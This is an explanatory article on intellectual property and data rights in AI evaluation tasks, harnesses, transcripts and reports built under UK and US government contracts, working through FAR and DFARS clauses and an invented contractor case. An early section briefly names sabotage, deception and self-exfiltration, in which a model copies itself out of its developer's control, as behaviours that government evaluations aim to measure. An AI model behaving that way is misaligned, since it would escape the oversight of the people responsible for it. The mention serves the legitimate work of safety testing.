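# Who owns AI evaluation tools built under government contracts: intellectual property, data rights, and the control of test material

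## What outside evaluators build for governments, and what can be owned in it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Governments test the most capable models mainly to learn whether they could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon, or could escape human control. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is responsible for this work. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), although NIST's newest notices call it CAISSI.

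Both bodies pay companies, nonprofit research groups and individual specialists to write some of their test questions, build the software that runs them on a model, and report the results. The contract terms decide who owns the questions, software and reports, and what each side may do with them afterwards. An agency that lacks permission to share a test cannot pass it to an allied government. A firm that signs away the rights to its testing software may have nothing to sell to its next customer. Once a test's answers become public, it soon measures very little, because developers can train their models on it, deliberately or not.

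### What the agencies buy

NIST (2025) described what it wanted in a "sources sought" notice that March, a form of market research that binds nobody. The planned tests would measure a model's skill at software engineering and AI research, and its capacity for sabotage, deception and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. A contractor would supply one or more of these: benchmarks with scoring mechanisms; tasks for automated testing, with data on how human experts perform on them; protocols for running the tests; and infrastructure for generating new tasks and environments. A contract could therefore produce only a list of questions, or only software.

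Purchases followed. NIST hired the firm Analygence for a year, at up to $2,095,338, to develop tasks that assess the cybersecurity capabilities of frontier models, according to the contract database HigherGov (2025). For chemistry and biology it chose the research contractor Battelle, as GovernmentContracts.us' *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) records. British purchases have grown from a contract of £232,518 in early 2024, which Contracts Finder (2024) lists, to a £5 million partnership in July 2025, the subject of DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). (DSIT is the science and technology department to which AISI belongs.)

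These notices use terms loosely. The British contract of 2024 was for "suites of tasks", or "evals". In a notice about a fund for buying outside evaluations, DSIT (2025) described them as "programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models". If a contract lists "the evaluation" as the deliverable, the two sides can reasonably disagree about whether that includes the software as well as the questions.

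### The parts of an evaluation

The documentation for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing framework, divides an evaluation into datasets, solvers and scorers. A dataset is typically a table with a prompt in one column and a target in the other. The target is either an exact answer or guidance for grading. Solvers get an answer from the model. The simplest sends the prompt and collects the reply, while others let the model use tools or criticise its first attempt. Scorers compare the reply with the target, either by matching text or by having a model grade it. Inspect also logs each run.

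A test suite consists of prompts, which are the tasks, and targets, which are the answer keys or rubrics. The harness is the software that gives the tasks to the model, lets it use tools, records what it does and computes scores. Prompting methods that suit one model are part of the solvers, but they can be transferred separately. In a 2024 bounty programme, the UK AI Security Institute offered £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and separately sought to buy or license "agent scaffolds", which are the tools, prompting procedures and error handling that help a model complete long tasks. Each run produces a transcript of the prompts and the model's outputs and actions. The harness computes the scores from the transcripts, and the evaluators use both to write a report.

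### Which rights attach to which part

Four kinds of intellectual property matter here. Copyright automatically protects the particular wording or code that a human author creates, but not ideas, methods or facts. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights over an invention for a limited term, but the inventor must apply for it and publish the method. The database right, which exists in Britain and the European Union but not in the United States, protects a substantial investment in gathering, checking or presenting a database's contents.

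The harness is the easiest part to protect. Copyright covers the code that programmers write, and a firm that keeps the source code private can also treat it as a trade secret. A new technical method in the harness might be patentable, though US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which rules out much software.

How far copyright protects a task depends largely on its length. A cyber task may come with a simulated network, planted files and several pages of instructions, and copyright covers that material much as it would a textbook exercise. A one-line question gets little or no protection, and a rival who reads it may write another that tests the same skill. One sample in the Inspect documentation describes a character who moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and asks where she will look for it. The story has a little original wording, but nobody can own the answer key, which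 is the word "pantry". A two-page rubric explaining what earns partial credit is closer to ordinary prose and much more expensive to write. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio* reproduces a notice in which AISI wanted its supplier to provide expert human baselines and expert grading along with the questions and rubrics.

Copyright may cover an original selection and arrangement of items even when it doesn't cover the items themselves. The EU also has a database right, but the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that it rewards only money spent on finding, checking and presenting data, not on creating it. A firm that gathers existing exam questions from many places may therefore have a better claim to this right than one that writes all its own questions.

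Trade secret law is the more useful protection for tasks that an evaluator means to keep unpublished. It can cover even a one-word answer key, and it protects against theft and leaks but not against someone who independently writes the same question. The protection ends once the material is public.

Prompting methods also depend on secrecy for protection, because copyright covers the text of a long prompt but not the technique that makes it work. Such know-how can sell for a substantial sum. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of the Licensing of Trade Secrets by Sandia National Laboratories* describes how Sandia, a privately managed government laboratory, licensed a manual on a manufacturing process, with associated software, to a private company for $470,000 in 2000. The technology had originated in Germany about twenty years earlier, so the company was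 presumably paying for what Sandia had learned about using it. An evaluator's knowledge of how to bring out one model's full ability probably becomes outdated faster, because developers replace their models so often.

Transcripts are the hardest part to classify, because a model wrote much of the text. In the United States, copyright covers AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression, and supplying prompts is not enough, according to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025). HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) explains the Office's reasoning that prompts are instructions that convey ideas, and that identical prompts can produce different outputs. The courts also require a human author, and on March 2, 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that rule in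 a case about a work with no traditional human contribution, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). An evaluator has an especially weak claim to a model's replies, since tests are usually meant to show what the model produces without a human shaping it. The same rule can apply to tasks. If a contractor builds software that uses a model to generate test questions, as NIST's notice would allow, copyright may protect the software but not the questions.

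British law could give a different answer for the same transcript. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated text is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and protection lasts 50 years. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) says this person is usually whoever entered the prompt, which would favour the evaluator. But the provision applies only to original works, and the modern test of originality requires an author's own creative choices, which a work without a human author can hardly show. The government acknowledged this contradiction and the lack of case law, and proposed removing the protection. It also thought EU copyright was unlikely to cover wholly AI-generated output.

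The developer of a model may not want copyright in its outputs; OpenAI told the British government that it does not claim any. A developer controls transcripts mainly through the confidentiality terms on which it lets an evaluator use the model. Those terms can matter a great deal to an agency, because a report is hard to check without the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute has released Transect, an open-source tool that evaluators use to check their interpretation of an agent's work against the transcript. A transcript also reproduces the prompts, so whoever receives a full set of transcripts receives most of the test.

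Bare scores have the weakest protection. Copyright does not cover facts, such as a model solving 43 of 120 tasks or the time a human expert needed for one of them. Anyone who learns such a figure lawfully and owes nobody a duty of confidence may repeat it. Copyright protects the prose and charts of the report, apart from any passages that a model drafted, but the report's findings may be repeated on the same terms as the scores.

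### Owning, licensing, holding and publishing

Knowing which right exists in each part does not settle who owns the part, who has a licence to use it, who has a copy, or who may publish it. These are often different parties.

A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. DeVecchio's *Taking the Mystery Out of Data Rights* explains that the standard US data rights clauses give the government a licence and leave ownership with the contractor, even where public money paid for all of the work. Boeing, for instance, delivered data on an electronic warfare system for the F-15 fighter under terms that let the Air Force use it for any purpose and disclose it to anyone. Contractors generally still own such data, according to LexBlog's *Technically Still Yours* (2020). But this ownership keeps only part of its commercial value, because Boeing could still license the data to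 others but could not stop the government from giving the same data away.

Having rights in an item is separate from having a copy of it. DeVecchio points out that the government acquires rights in everything the clauses cover, even if it is never delivered. To get a copy, the agency must list the item as a deliverable or rely on a further clause that lets it order delivery later. This reading favors contractors, whom DeVecchio advises, but the distinction can also work against them. The aircraft maker Sikorsky objected when the Air Force asked for detailed data of a kind that the defense rules exempt from one broad grant of rights. PubKGroup reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears such protests, held that rights and delivery are legally distinct, so the exemption did not affect whether the government could contract for delivery. DeVecchio's firm, Morrison Foerster,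 commented that the Air Force "gets away with its definition" in this way. Agencies also overlook this distinction. GAO (2025) found that staff on weapon programs do not always plan properly for the data rights they need.

A lawsuit over video conferencing software shows that the four questions of who owns a program, who may use it, who holds it and who may distribute it can have different answers. Sandia's operating company had written a program called CLERVER under its contract with the Department of Energy. In December 1993 John Gilmore asked the department for a copy, including the source code, under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that opens federal agency records to the public. He meant to put it on the internet. *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 1998) sets out each party's position on the day of the request. Sandia owned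 the copyright, along with patent rights in an invention inside the program. The department had a non-exclusive licence to use CLERVER for government purposes. Sandia held the software and its documentation and, subject to the government's licence, had the right to distribute the program to the public.

Gilmore lost his claim to the software. The judge held that CLERVER was not an agency record because the department had only a restricted licence and so did not control it. He added that the software would have been exempt anyway. According to the US Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1998), he reasoned that free copies on the internet would have reduced the value of Sandia's copyright to zero. The decision comes from a single trial court and should not be read too broadly. The judge cited an earlier appeal ruling that treated copyrighted photographs in a government file as agency records.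 An agency with an unrestricted licence and a copy on its own servers would find it harder to argue that it lacked control.

### An invented example

The following case is fictional, though its subject resembles that of the Analygence order. Quillback, a small company, has a working harness that it built with its own money. It has also half-built a scheduling module, which decides which test runs on which machine and when. An agency then gives Quillback an award for cyber evaluations. Under the award, the company finishes the module with both its own and public money. It also produces 120 new cyber tasks with answer keys, some written by subcontracted experts. It tunes its prompts to an unreleased model, which the developer has made available in confidence, and runs the tasks on that model. The award lists two deliverables, the transcripts and a report.

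| Part | Who paid | Who has a copy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Quillback, before the award | Quillback |
| Scheduling module | Quillback at first, then Quillback and the agency | Quillback |
| 120 tasks and answer keys | The agency | Quillback; the transcripts also show the agency the task prompts |
| Prompts tuned to the model | The agency | Quillback; the transcripts also show the agency their text |
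| Transcripts | The agency | Quillback and the agency |
| Scores and report | The agency | Quillback and the agency |

The scheduling module has its own row because, as DeVecchio explains, US rules require funding to be traced for each separable component rather than for the whole product.

The agency will want to run the same tasks on the next model, perhaps through a different contractor. If it has only the transcripts, it can read most of the test but cannot run it. Quillback wants to sell its harness to other customers and would also like to reuse the tasks.

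The subcontracted experts may own more than either party assumes, because in the United States an independent writer normally owns the copyright in what he or she writes. The Copyright Act lets a company and a writer agree, in a signed document, to treat certain commissioned works as made for hire, including "a test" and "answer material for a test". The company is then the legal author. If Quillback signed no such agreement with the experts, and obtained no assignment or licence either, it may have promised the agency rights that it does not have.

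The developer wants to keep the abilities of its unreleased model confidential, and may want to check the report for mistakes before anyone else reads it. Its interest in the tasks creates a problem for everyone involved, because if the model runs on the developer's own servers, every prompt passes through them and the developer could keep a copy of the test. Other governments' institutes also have a stake. AISI and CAISI have already run a joint evaluation, and a partner institute that wanted to repeat Quillback's tests would need the tasks, a harness to run them, and permission from whoever is entitled to give it.

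## The standard US civilian clause: what the government gets and what the contractor keeps

If a civilian agency such as NIST hired Quillback, one contract clause settles most of the questions that the award raises. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) contains the US government's purchasing rules and the standard clauses that contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, put into their agreements. The usual clause for recorded information is *52.227-14 Rights in Data-General* (2014), which has a basic text and five optional changes to it, called Alternates. *Subpart 27.4* of the FAR contains the instructions for choosing among them. The Defense Department follows separate rules.

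The choice of Alternate can reverse the result on an important point, so it isn't enough to know that a contract contains 52.227-14.

### What counts as data

The clause applies to "data", which means recorded information in any form, including source code, test questions, logs and reports. It does not cover financial and management information about the contract, or unrecorded information. If Quillback's engineers learn how to get a model to complete a long task but never record the method, the government gets no rights in it.

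The clause distinguishes computer software from other data. Software means programs, together with the source code, algorithms, flow charts and design details from which a programmer could recreate them. User manuals do not count as software, and neither do computer databases, which are collections of recorded information that a computer can store and process.

A harness is therefore software. A table of prompts and targets is a database, even if it sits in the same repository as the harness. Transcripts are probably databases too, since the harness writes them for other programs to read. These labels matter because the government's rights in copyrighted software are narrower than its rights in other copyrighted data.

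Some evaluation material is only partly software. A cyber task may include written instructions, which are not software, and scripts that build a simulated network, which are. Prompts are harder to classify. The clause describes a program as instructions that "allow or cause a computer to perform a specific operation", and an English instruction to a language model arguably does that, although the result is much less predictable. The current text dates from 2014, before this question had any practical importance. A contractor with valuable prompts would benefit from a contract that names them and assigns them to one category.

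### Unlimited rights in new work

The government receives unlimited rights in data "first produced in the performance of this contract". It may use, copy, change, disclose, and publicly distribute the data for any purpose, and let others do the same. An agency with unlimited rights in Quillback's 120 tasks may give them to a competitor to run on the next model, send them to AISI, or post them online, without owing Quillback anything more.

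Delivery affects the government's rights only in material that the contractor did not first produce under the contract. When the contractor delivers such material, the government gets unlimited rights in manuals and training material that explain how to install, run or maintain what it bought, and in "form, fit, and function data", which describe what something does and how it connects to other things. It also gets unlimited rights in everything else delivered without a valid restriction.

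The phrase "first produced" refers to when and why someone created the material, not who paid for it. But the clause protects a contractor's own software only if it was developed "at private expense", which the clause does not define. The two tests usually give the same answer, but they can conflict over Quillback's scheduling module because both sides paid for the later work on it. The agency can argue that all the code written during the award was first produced in performing it. Quillback can reply that the code it paid for was private work that happened at the same time. Dated code changes and time sheets would probably decide the matter, so Quillback should have kept the two kinds of work separate from the start.

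The civilian clause has no middle category for mixed funding. However, *Subpart 27.4* allows a contracting officer to accept less than unlimited rights when a contractor shares the cost of research and the two contributions are hard to separate. As a guide, it suggests that the contractor should bear about half of the contract's total cost. Even then, the agency must be able to use the data for agreed government purposes. Such terms can cover a single piece of work, so they could suit the scheduling module, but Quillback would have to negotiate them.

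Fixing a bug in the old harness during the award does not give the government unlimited rights in the fix, because the definition of protected private software includes "minor modifications". The clause sets no threshold for what is minor, though a corrected date format surely qualifies and a new system for running models in parallel probably does not.

### Permission to assert copyright

Quillback still owns any copyright in its new work, but the clause requires a contractor to get the contracting officer's written permission before asserting copyright in data first produced under the contract. No permission is needed for scientific and technical articles in journals, conference proceedings and similar publications.

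A contractor without permission to claim copyright may normally still use and sell the new work, but it has no way to stop others from copying it, including a competitor that received it from the agency. It would also have trouble enforcing an open-source licence, because its conditions rest on copyright.

To get permission, the contractor describes the material or supplies a copy, and explains how it intends to publish or otherwise use it. The contracting officer should generally agree if copyright would improve the distribution or use of the material. *Subpart 27.4* lists five exceptions:

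- The material is a report of the agency's official views, or one that a statute requires the agency to prepare.
- The government will use it mainly internally.
- The agency itself distributes material of that type to the public.
- The government decides that limiting distribution is in the national interest.
- The government decides that the material should circulate without restriction.

Evaluation work fits several of these exceptions unusually well. Held-out test items are for internal use almost by definition, and a test of biological weapons knowledge may also fall under the national-interest exception. If the agency plans to give a harness away, it can rely on the last exception. A contractor may therefore face more resistance when asking for copyright in evaluation material than in, say, a weather model.

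A contractor that gets permission must mark the work with a copyright notice and an acknowledgment of government sponsorship, including the contract number. If it leaves these off, the government may treat the material as unlimited rights data.

The clause also covers older material that a contractor includes in a deliverable. If Quillback fills out its suite with twenty questions from a published benchmark, it must identify them and obtain a licence for the government as broad as the one the government would get in copyrighted new work, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise. A benchmark released only for noncommercial use might not come with rights that broad.

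### The software exception

Now suppose an agency pays Quillback to write a completely new harness. The agency starts with unlimited rights, so it could post the source code online. Quillback hopes to sell the harness to banks and AI developers, so it then asks for permission to assert copyright, and the contracting officer agrees by letter.

After that letter, once the contractor asserts copyright, the government's rights come from a copyright licence. This licence covers public distribution of reports, task tables and other non-software data, but not of software. The government may still copy and modify the harness, perform or display it publicly, and have others do these things on its behalf, but it may no longer distribute copies to the public. The agency therefore can't open-source a program it paid for in full, and may discover this only when it tries to create a public code repository.

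The rule presumably protects the contractor's market, since few customers will pay for software that an agency gives away. The judge had the same concern about the free release of Sandia's video conferencing program. The rule seems reasonable for ordinary business software, because a contractor that can sell its software has a reason to maintain it. It suits evaluation software less well, because outside researchers need to read and run a harness to check how it computes its scores.

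An agency can avoid the problem if it acts in time. After consulting the agency's lawyers, a contracting officer may obtain a wider licence if the officer finds that this will substantially enhance distribution. The contractor must then state the scope of that licence prominently on the material. The officer could also refuse permission, or grant it on condition that the contractor releases the code under an open-source licence.

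The same problem can arise in university contracts without anyone writing a letter. Alternate IV allows a contractor to assert copyright in all its new work without asking, and agencies generally must use it in contracts for basic or applied research done only by universities. They must not use it if one purpose of the contract is to develop software for the government to distribute to the public. An agency therefore has to decide whether it wants a public harness when it writes the contract. If it decides a year later, the university may already have the right to refuse.

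If the agency published the harness anyway, the contractor's only remedy would be a claim for money in the Court of Federal Claims. According to Part 27 of the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the regulation that agencies have been applying since 2025, this is the only remedy by statute for copyright infringement by or for the government. No court can order the government to stop, so in practice the agency could publish the code and risk paying damages. But a company that downloaded the code for its own purposes would not be acting for the government and would have no valid licence. The open-source release would therefore have little value, because users could not safely rely on it.

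The government's right to share the harness with a foreign institute is less clear. Giving one copy to AISI is not obviously distribution "to the public", but the licence covers acts "by or on behalf of the Government" of the United States, and AISI would be using the harness for British purposes. An agency that expects to share its software with allies should have the contract cover this expressly.

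### Material the contractor paid for itself

Quillback built its main harness before the award. Under the clause, such a program is restricted computer software, meaning software developed at private expense that is a trade secret, confidential commercial information or copyrighted. Other privately funded material can qualify as limited rights data.

Under the basic text, the contractor may protect this material by withholding it, even if the contract would otherwise require delivery. The contractor must identify what it is withholding and supply form, fit and function data instead. For the harness, these data describe where it comes from, what it does and how well it must perform, but exclude its source code and algorithms.

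The basic text has no procedure for delivering private material under restrictions. A contractor that voluntarily sends its harness to the agency, for example to help someone reproduce a score, risks giving the government unlimited rights in it unless the two sides have agreed separate licence terms. Marking the files "proprietary" may not help, because the basic text does not authorise that marking.

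If the agency needs the harness itself, the contracting officer should include Alternate III, which lets the agency require delivery with restricted rights. The government may then run the program on the computer it was acquired for, or on a backup or replacement, and keep archive copies. It may also modify the program and combine it with other software. It may let its support contractors use the program for the same purposes, but may not pass it to anyone else. These terms suit a program installed on a particular computer, while an agency today would probably run a harness on rented servers. *Subpart 27.4* advises contracting officers to consider networking and remote access, and lets them negotiate different terms.

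Alternate II does the same for limited rights data, such as a bank of confidential questions that Quillback wrote for earlier customers. The government may use the questions internally but may disclose them outside government only for purposes that the contract lists in a notice on the material. *Subpart 27.4* gives examples of such purposes, including evaluation by people outside government, use by other contractors in the same program, and release to a foreign government for information or evaluation where US interests require it. If NIST wanted to share a privately written question bank with AISI, the permission would have to appear in this notice.

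Question banks pose a further difficulty because the basic definition protects confidential data only if it relates to "items, components, or processes" that the contractor developed at private expense. A virology question, unlike a drawing of a pump, does not obviously relate to any of these. Alternate I removes the requirement and protects any confidential data that the contractor developed with its own money. Agencies may use it when the contract does not involve items, components or processes that the government intends to acquire, which is true of many evaluation contracts. A contractor with a valuable question bank should ask for Alternate I.

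Alternate V lets the agency inspect withheld material at the contractor's premises for up to three years after accepting all the deliverables. The agency may inspect the material to verify that it is private or to evaluate the contractor's work. An agency that doubts a score could send someone to read the scoring code in Quillback's office without taking a copy. The inspector may come from outside government, but Quillback may object to an inspector who has a conflict of interest.

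Contracting officers can learn before signing which of these Alternates they will need. Under a companion provision, 52.227-15, bidders list the data they expect to deliver with less than unlimited rights. According to a Federal Register notice (2026), bidders should also identify the proprietary data they would use in the work, so that the officer can decide whether to require its delivery.

### Markings

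If a contractor delivers data without restrictive markings, the clause treats the data as delivered with unlimited rights, and the government is not liable for disclosing it. The contractor normally has six months after delivery to ask for permission to add the missing notice at its own expense, but only if the agency has not already disclosed the data outside government without restriction. The contractor must show that it left the notice off by accident and that the notice would have been proper. It must also accept that the government is not liable for any disclosure or use of the data before the notice was added.

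Under Alternate III, if a contractor delivers its private software with only an ordinary copyright notice at the top of each file, the government gets just restricted rights to use it but has no duty to keep it secret. For a company whose harness is a trade secret, losing that secrecy could matter more than keeping the limits on use.

Contractors also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Quillback marks the 120 tasks "proprietary", although the agency has unlimited rights in them. The agency may return the files or start cancelling the marking, but it cannot ignore the marking. To cancel it, the contracting officer must first write to Quillback and allow at least 60 days for it to justify the marking. If Quillback does not reply, the agency may disregard the marking. If Quillback replies, the officer can reject its reasons only with the agreement of the head of the contracting office, and Quillback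 then has 90 days to sue. The agency must respect the marking until the dispute ends. An improper marking can therefore delay sharing for months, and by then the model the agency wanted to test may be out of date.

### Getting a copy

Having rights in data does not give the government a copy, so *Subpart 27.4* instructs agencies to specify in the contract the data that the contractor must deliver. For an evaluation, a complete list would include the source code, tasks, answer keys and rubrics, full logs and setup instructions.

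Agencies can fix some omissions through another clause, 52.227-16, which lets the contracting officer order data that the contractor first produced or specifically used in the work. The order can come at any time during the contract or within three years after the agency accepts all the deliverables. The agency pays the contractor for converting, copying and delivering the data, but not for the rights, which the government already has. Contracting officers should normally include this clause in research and development contracts unless they think they know all their data needs at the outset. The main exception is university research worth $500,000 or less.

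The agency's right to order data later does not override the contractor's right to withhold private material, so the agency still needs Alternate II or III to obtain that material. The two sides may also agree in advance to exempt certain items from later orders, and the contracting officer may release the contractor from its duty to keep particular files. Because transcripts take up a lot of storage, an agency could easily agree to their deletion before anyone thinks of re-examining them.

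The limits on software especially affect open-source release. Unless an agency has an established program for distributing software, it should not use 52.227-16 to order more software solely to release it to the public. When an agency orders software for internal use, the contracting officer should consider leaving out the source code if the contractor shows that this would help it sell the product. An agency that forgot to list the source code of its harness may therefore be unable to get it through 52.227-16.

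### Quillback's award, part by part

The table assumes that Quillback's award contains 52.227-16 and the basic text of 52.227-14, with no Alternates. As before, the only listed deliverables are the transcripts and the report.

| Part | Government's rights | What Quillback keeps | How the agency gets a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | None while Quillback withholds it | Ownership and secrecy, including for minor fixes | Only through Alternate III or a separate licence |
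| Scheduling module | Unlimited in code first produced under the award; none in the older code, if Quillback can separate it | Ownership; needs permission to assert copyright in the new code | An order under 52.227-16 for the new code |
| 120 tasks and answer keys | Unlimited | Any copyright that the experts do not hold; needs permission to assert it | An order under 52.227-16 |
| Prompts tuned to the model | Unlimited in whatever Quillback recorded | Unrecorded know-how; same copyright position as the tasks | The transcripts show the text; an order brings usable files |
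| Transcripts | Unlimited | Its own copy, subject to its promises to the developer | Delivery under the award |
| Scores and report | Unlimited | Its own copy; may assert copyright in a journal article without permission | Delivery under the award |

The answer keys are the most useful item the agency is missing. It already has full rights to them and can order them cheaply, but it must place the order within the three years. Without 52.227-16 in the contract, the agency would have to bargain for a copy of answer keys it is already free to publish, and Quillback could set the price.

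The transcripts often record the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends to the model, some of which Quillback wrote at its own expense years earlier. If Quillback delivers these passages without restriction, the government may acquire unlimited rights in them. Quillback should remove them before delivery or arrange for Alternate II, or Alternate III if they count as software.

The clause covers recorded information whether or not copyright protects it, so the government's rights in the model's replies are the same even if nobody owns a copyright in them. But the developer that lent the model is not a party to the contract. If Quillback promised the developer confidentiality and then gave the agency unlimited rights in the same transcripts, it may be unable to keep both promises.

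The subcontracted experts present a similar risk. The clause requires Quillback to obtain from its subcontractors all the rights Quillback owes the government. If an expert refuses to grant those rights, Quillback must notify the contracting officer and may not award the subcontract without written authorization. If Quillback forgot to get a signature, an expert who still owns the copyright in some tasks could claim money from the United States but could not stop the agency from using those tasks.

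### Assigning the copyright to the government

All of this assumes that the contractor keeps its copyright. Except in basic and applied research by universities, *Subpart 27.4* allows agencies to require contractors to assign the copyright in new work to the government or to someone else. An agency can do this only if its supplement to the FAR provides for it and the contract expressly includes the requirement.

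The Commerce Department, the parent of NIST and CAISI, has a copyright-assignment clause in its supplement, at 48 CFR 1352.227-70. Companies bidding for CAISI work can check the solicitation for that number, since the clause would change several rows of the table. Federal employees' work has no copyright in the United States, but the government can own a copyright that somebody else transfers to it. After an assignment, the agency could release a harness under an open-source licence and enforce the licence's conditions. The software exception would no longer prevent this, because it depends on the contractor holding the copyright.

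An assignment would be a much greater concession for Quillback than unlimited rights. Quillback would no longer own the tasks or the new code, and could reuse them only as the contract allowed. It should ask for a written licence back and make sure that the assignment covers only material first produced under the award, so that the older harness is excluded.

### Which text is in force

The 2014 clause remains in the codified FAR, but many contracting officers now use replacement text. In April 2025 an executive order called for a FAR containing only provisions required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, then published new text for each part. Agencies have adopted it through class deviations, which instruct their contracting officers to use the new text in place of the codified rules. The Department of Transportation adopted the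 new Part 27 with immediate effect. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the Council's model deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The *FAR Overhaul* website lists agencies' deviations by part, so a bidder can check what the Commerce Department has done about Part 27.

The overhauled text keeps 52.227-14, its Alternates and 52.227-16, and agencies must still specify what the contractor will deliver. Most of what it removes is policy that favored contractors. It drops the codified rules' instructions to balance the government's needs against the contractor's legitimate proprietary interests and to keep demands for data to a minimum. It also drops the guidance that agencies should not normally demand unlimited rights in privately funded material as a condition of the contract, and should pay fairly for any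 greater rights they need.

The section on shared-cost research is also gone, although a later passage still mentions such contracts. A company in Quillback's position could still ask for special terms for its scheduling module, but it could no longer cite the 50 percent guideline.

These deletions matter most before the parties sign a contract. Quillback can still withhold its harness under the clause, and a criminal statute still forbids federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without authority. But a contracting officer who demands unlimited rights in that harness as a condition of the award no longer goes against written policy. A small company that badly wants its first government contract may find that demand hard to refuse.

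The FAR Council is turning the overhaul into permanent regulation. Its first proposed rules, in June 2026, did not cover Part 27 (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). Part 27 followed on September 18, in a second group covering 16 parts. Comments were due by October 19, and Wiley notes that the proposals gave no date for final rules. Until a final rule takes effect, the codified text and the deviations coexist, and the version in a contract governs that contract.

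The clause's number may change too. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (Wiley, 2026) reports that the Council is considering moving all clauses to a new subpart, where their numbers would begin with 52.4. Earlier evaluation contracts would still cite 52.227-14, so an agency combining test material from several years might have to work with two sets of clause numbers to determine its rights in each piece.

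## The US defense rules and government purpose rights

Under the defense rules, the government's rights in new work depend mainly on who paid for it, whereas under the civilian clause they depend mainly on whether the contractor first produced it under the contract. The defense rules also have a separate licence for work that both sides paid for, such as Quillback's scheduling module.

These rules are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers at the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, have applied replacement text from the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026-O0036). The deviation combines the older clauses on technical data and software into one, 252.227-7989, and stays in force until the department withdraws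 it or makes it permanent. Contracts signed before February 2026 normally keep the older clauses, which have the same categories of licence.

### The defense agreement for AI testing

A civilian agency can also end up with defense terms, because any US agency may use the Pentagon's blanket purchase agreement for AI tests. Under this agreement, vendors accept general terms in advance, and agencies then place individual orders. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office, set it up in early 2022 with 79 vendors, 44 of them small businesses, according to GovCon Wire's *JAIC Announces Selection of 79 Vendors for AI Test & Evaluation BPA* (2022). JAIC announced that each vendor's agreement could be worth up to $15 million.

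Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)* explains that agencies can order commercial AI tools, the development of new ones, and the use of such tools to test models. CDAO, the office that absorbed JAIC, also lists dataset curation and test harness development among the services. The agreement is still in use. According to HigherGov, the ordering period for one vendor, Scale AI, now ends on January 27, 2027, a year later than planned.

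The agreement comes with an intellectual property matrix to help agencies draft their requirements, and CDAO offers expert help with intellectual property rights. But CDAO's one-page summary lists that help in the last of four steps, alongside administration after the award. By then, the order's clauses have already settled most of the rights. GAO counts obtaining the necessary data rights among the government's long-standing difficulties in buying AI. A civilian contracting officer who orders a harness this way should check which data clause the order contains before signing it.

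### Who paid, and for which piece

The government gets restricted rights in software that a contractor developed entirely with private money, and limited rights in privately funded technical data (recorded scientific or technical information other than software). It gets unlimited rights if it paid for all of the development, and government purpose rights if the funding was mixed.

The rules count money as "private" unless the contractor charged it directly to a government contract. Overhead therefore counts as private, including internal research whose cost a company spreads across all its customers, even though the government reimburses part of that overhead through the prices it pays.

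Mixed funding requires no minimum share from either side. A small but genuine private contribution turns a publicly funded component into a mixed one, and a small direct charge to a government contract does the same to a privately funded component. Contractors therefore have a reason to put some of their own money into every component they hope to sell. A loss on a fixed-price contract does not count as a private contribution, however. If Quillback agrees to write a program for $400,000 and spends $500,000, the government still gets unlimited rights.

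The Office of the Assistant Secretary of War tells agencies to trace the funding of software at the "lowest practicable segregable portion", such as a subroutine that performs one function. The older text used the same test. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) explains that the government will often get unlimited rights in a working subroutine that the contractor first wrote under the contract, and government purpose rights in an older one that the contractor modified under it. The contractor generally has to prove what it paid for, so it needs records that connect each piece of code to an account.

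Such records may be impossible to produce for software produced by machine learning. Evans and Conroy give the example of a neural network that a contractor trains on new data under a contract. The training may change only a small part of the network, but the contractor may be unable to show which part. An evaluator could easily have this problem with a model that grades answers. If Quillback had trained a grader with its own money and then retrained it under the award, it would probably have to accept government purpose rights in the whole grader.

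The government's rights also depend on when a program became "developed", meaning that it had run successfully and testing showed it could reasonably be expected to do its job. Quillback's harness met this standard before the award, but the half-built scheduling module did not, so the agency's money helped to develop the module. If Quillback had finished and tested a simple version of the module a week before signing, it could have claimed restricted rights in that version.

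Defense contracting officers may not require a bidder to give up its rights in privately developed software as a condition of award, with some listed exceptions. The civilian rewrite dropped its similar guidance, so a small company has firmer written protection when it bargains with the Pentagon than with a civilian agency. But the defense text is carelessly drafted, since its software provision refers to exceptions in paragraphs 12 to 15 of a list that ends at 11.

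### What government purpose rights allow

Government purpose rights let US officials use, modify, copy and disclose the material within the government without restriction. Officials may also release it outside the government and authorise recipients to do the same things, but only "for United States Government purposes".

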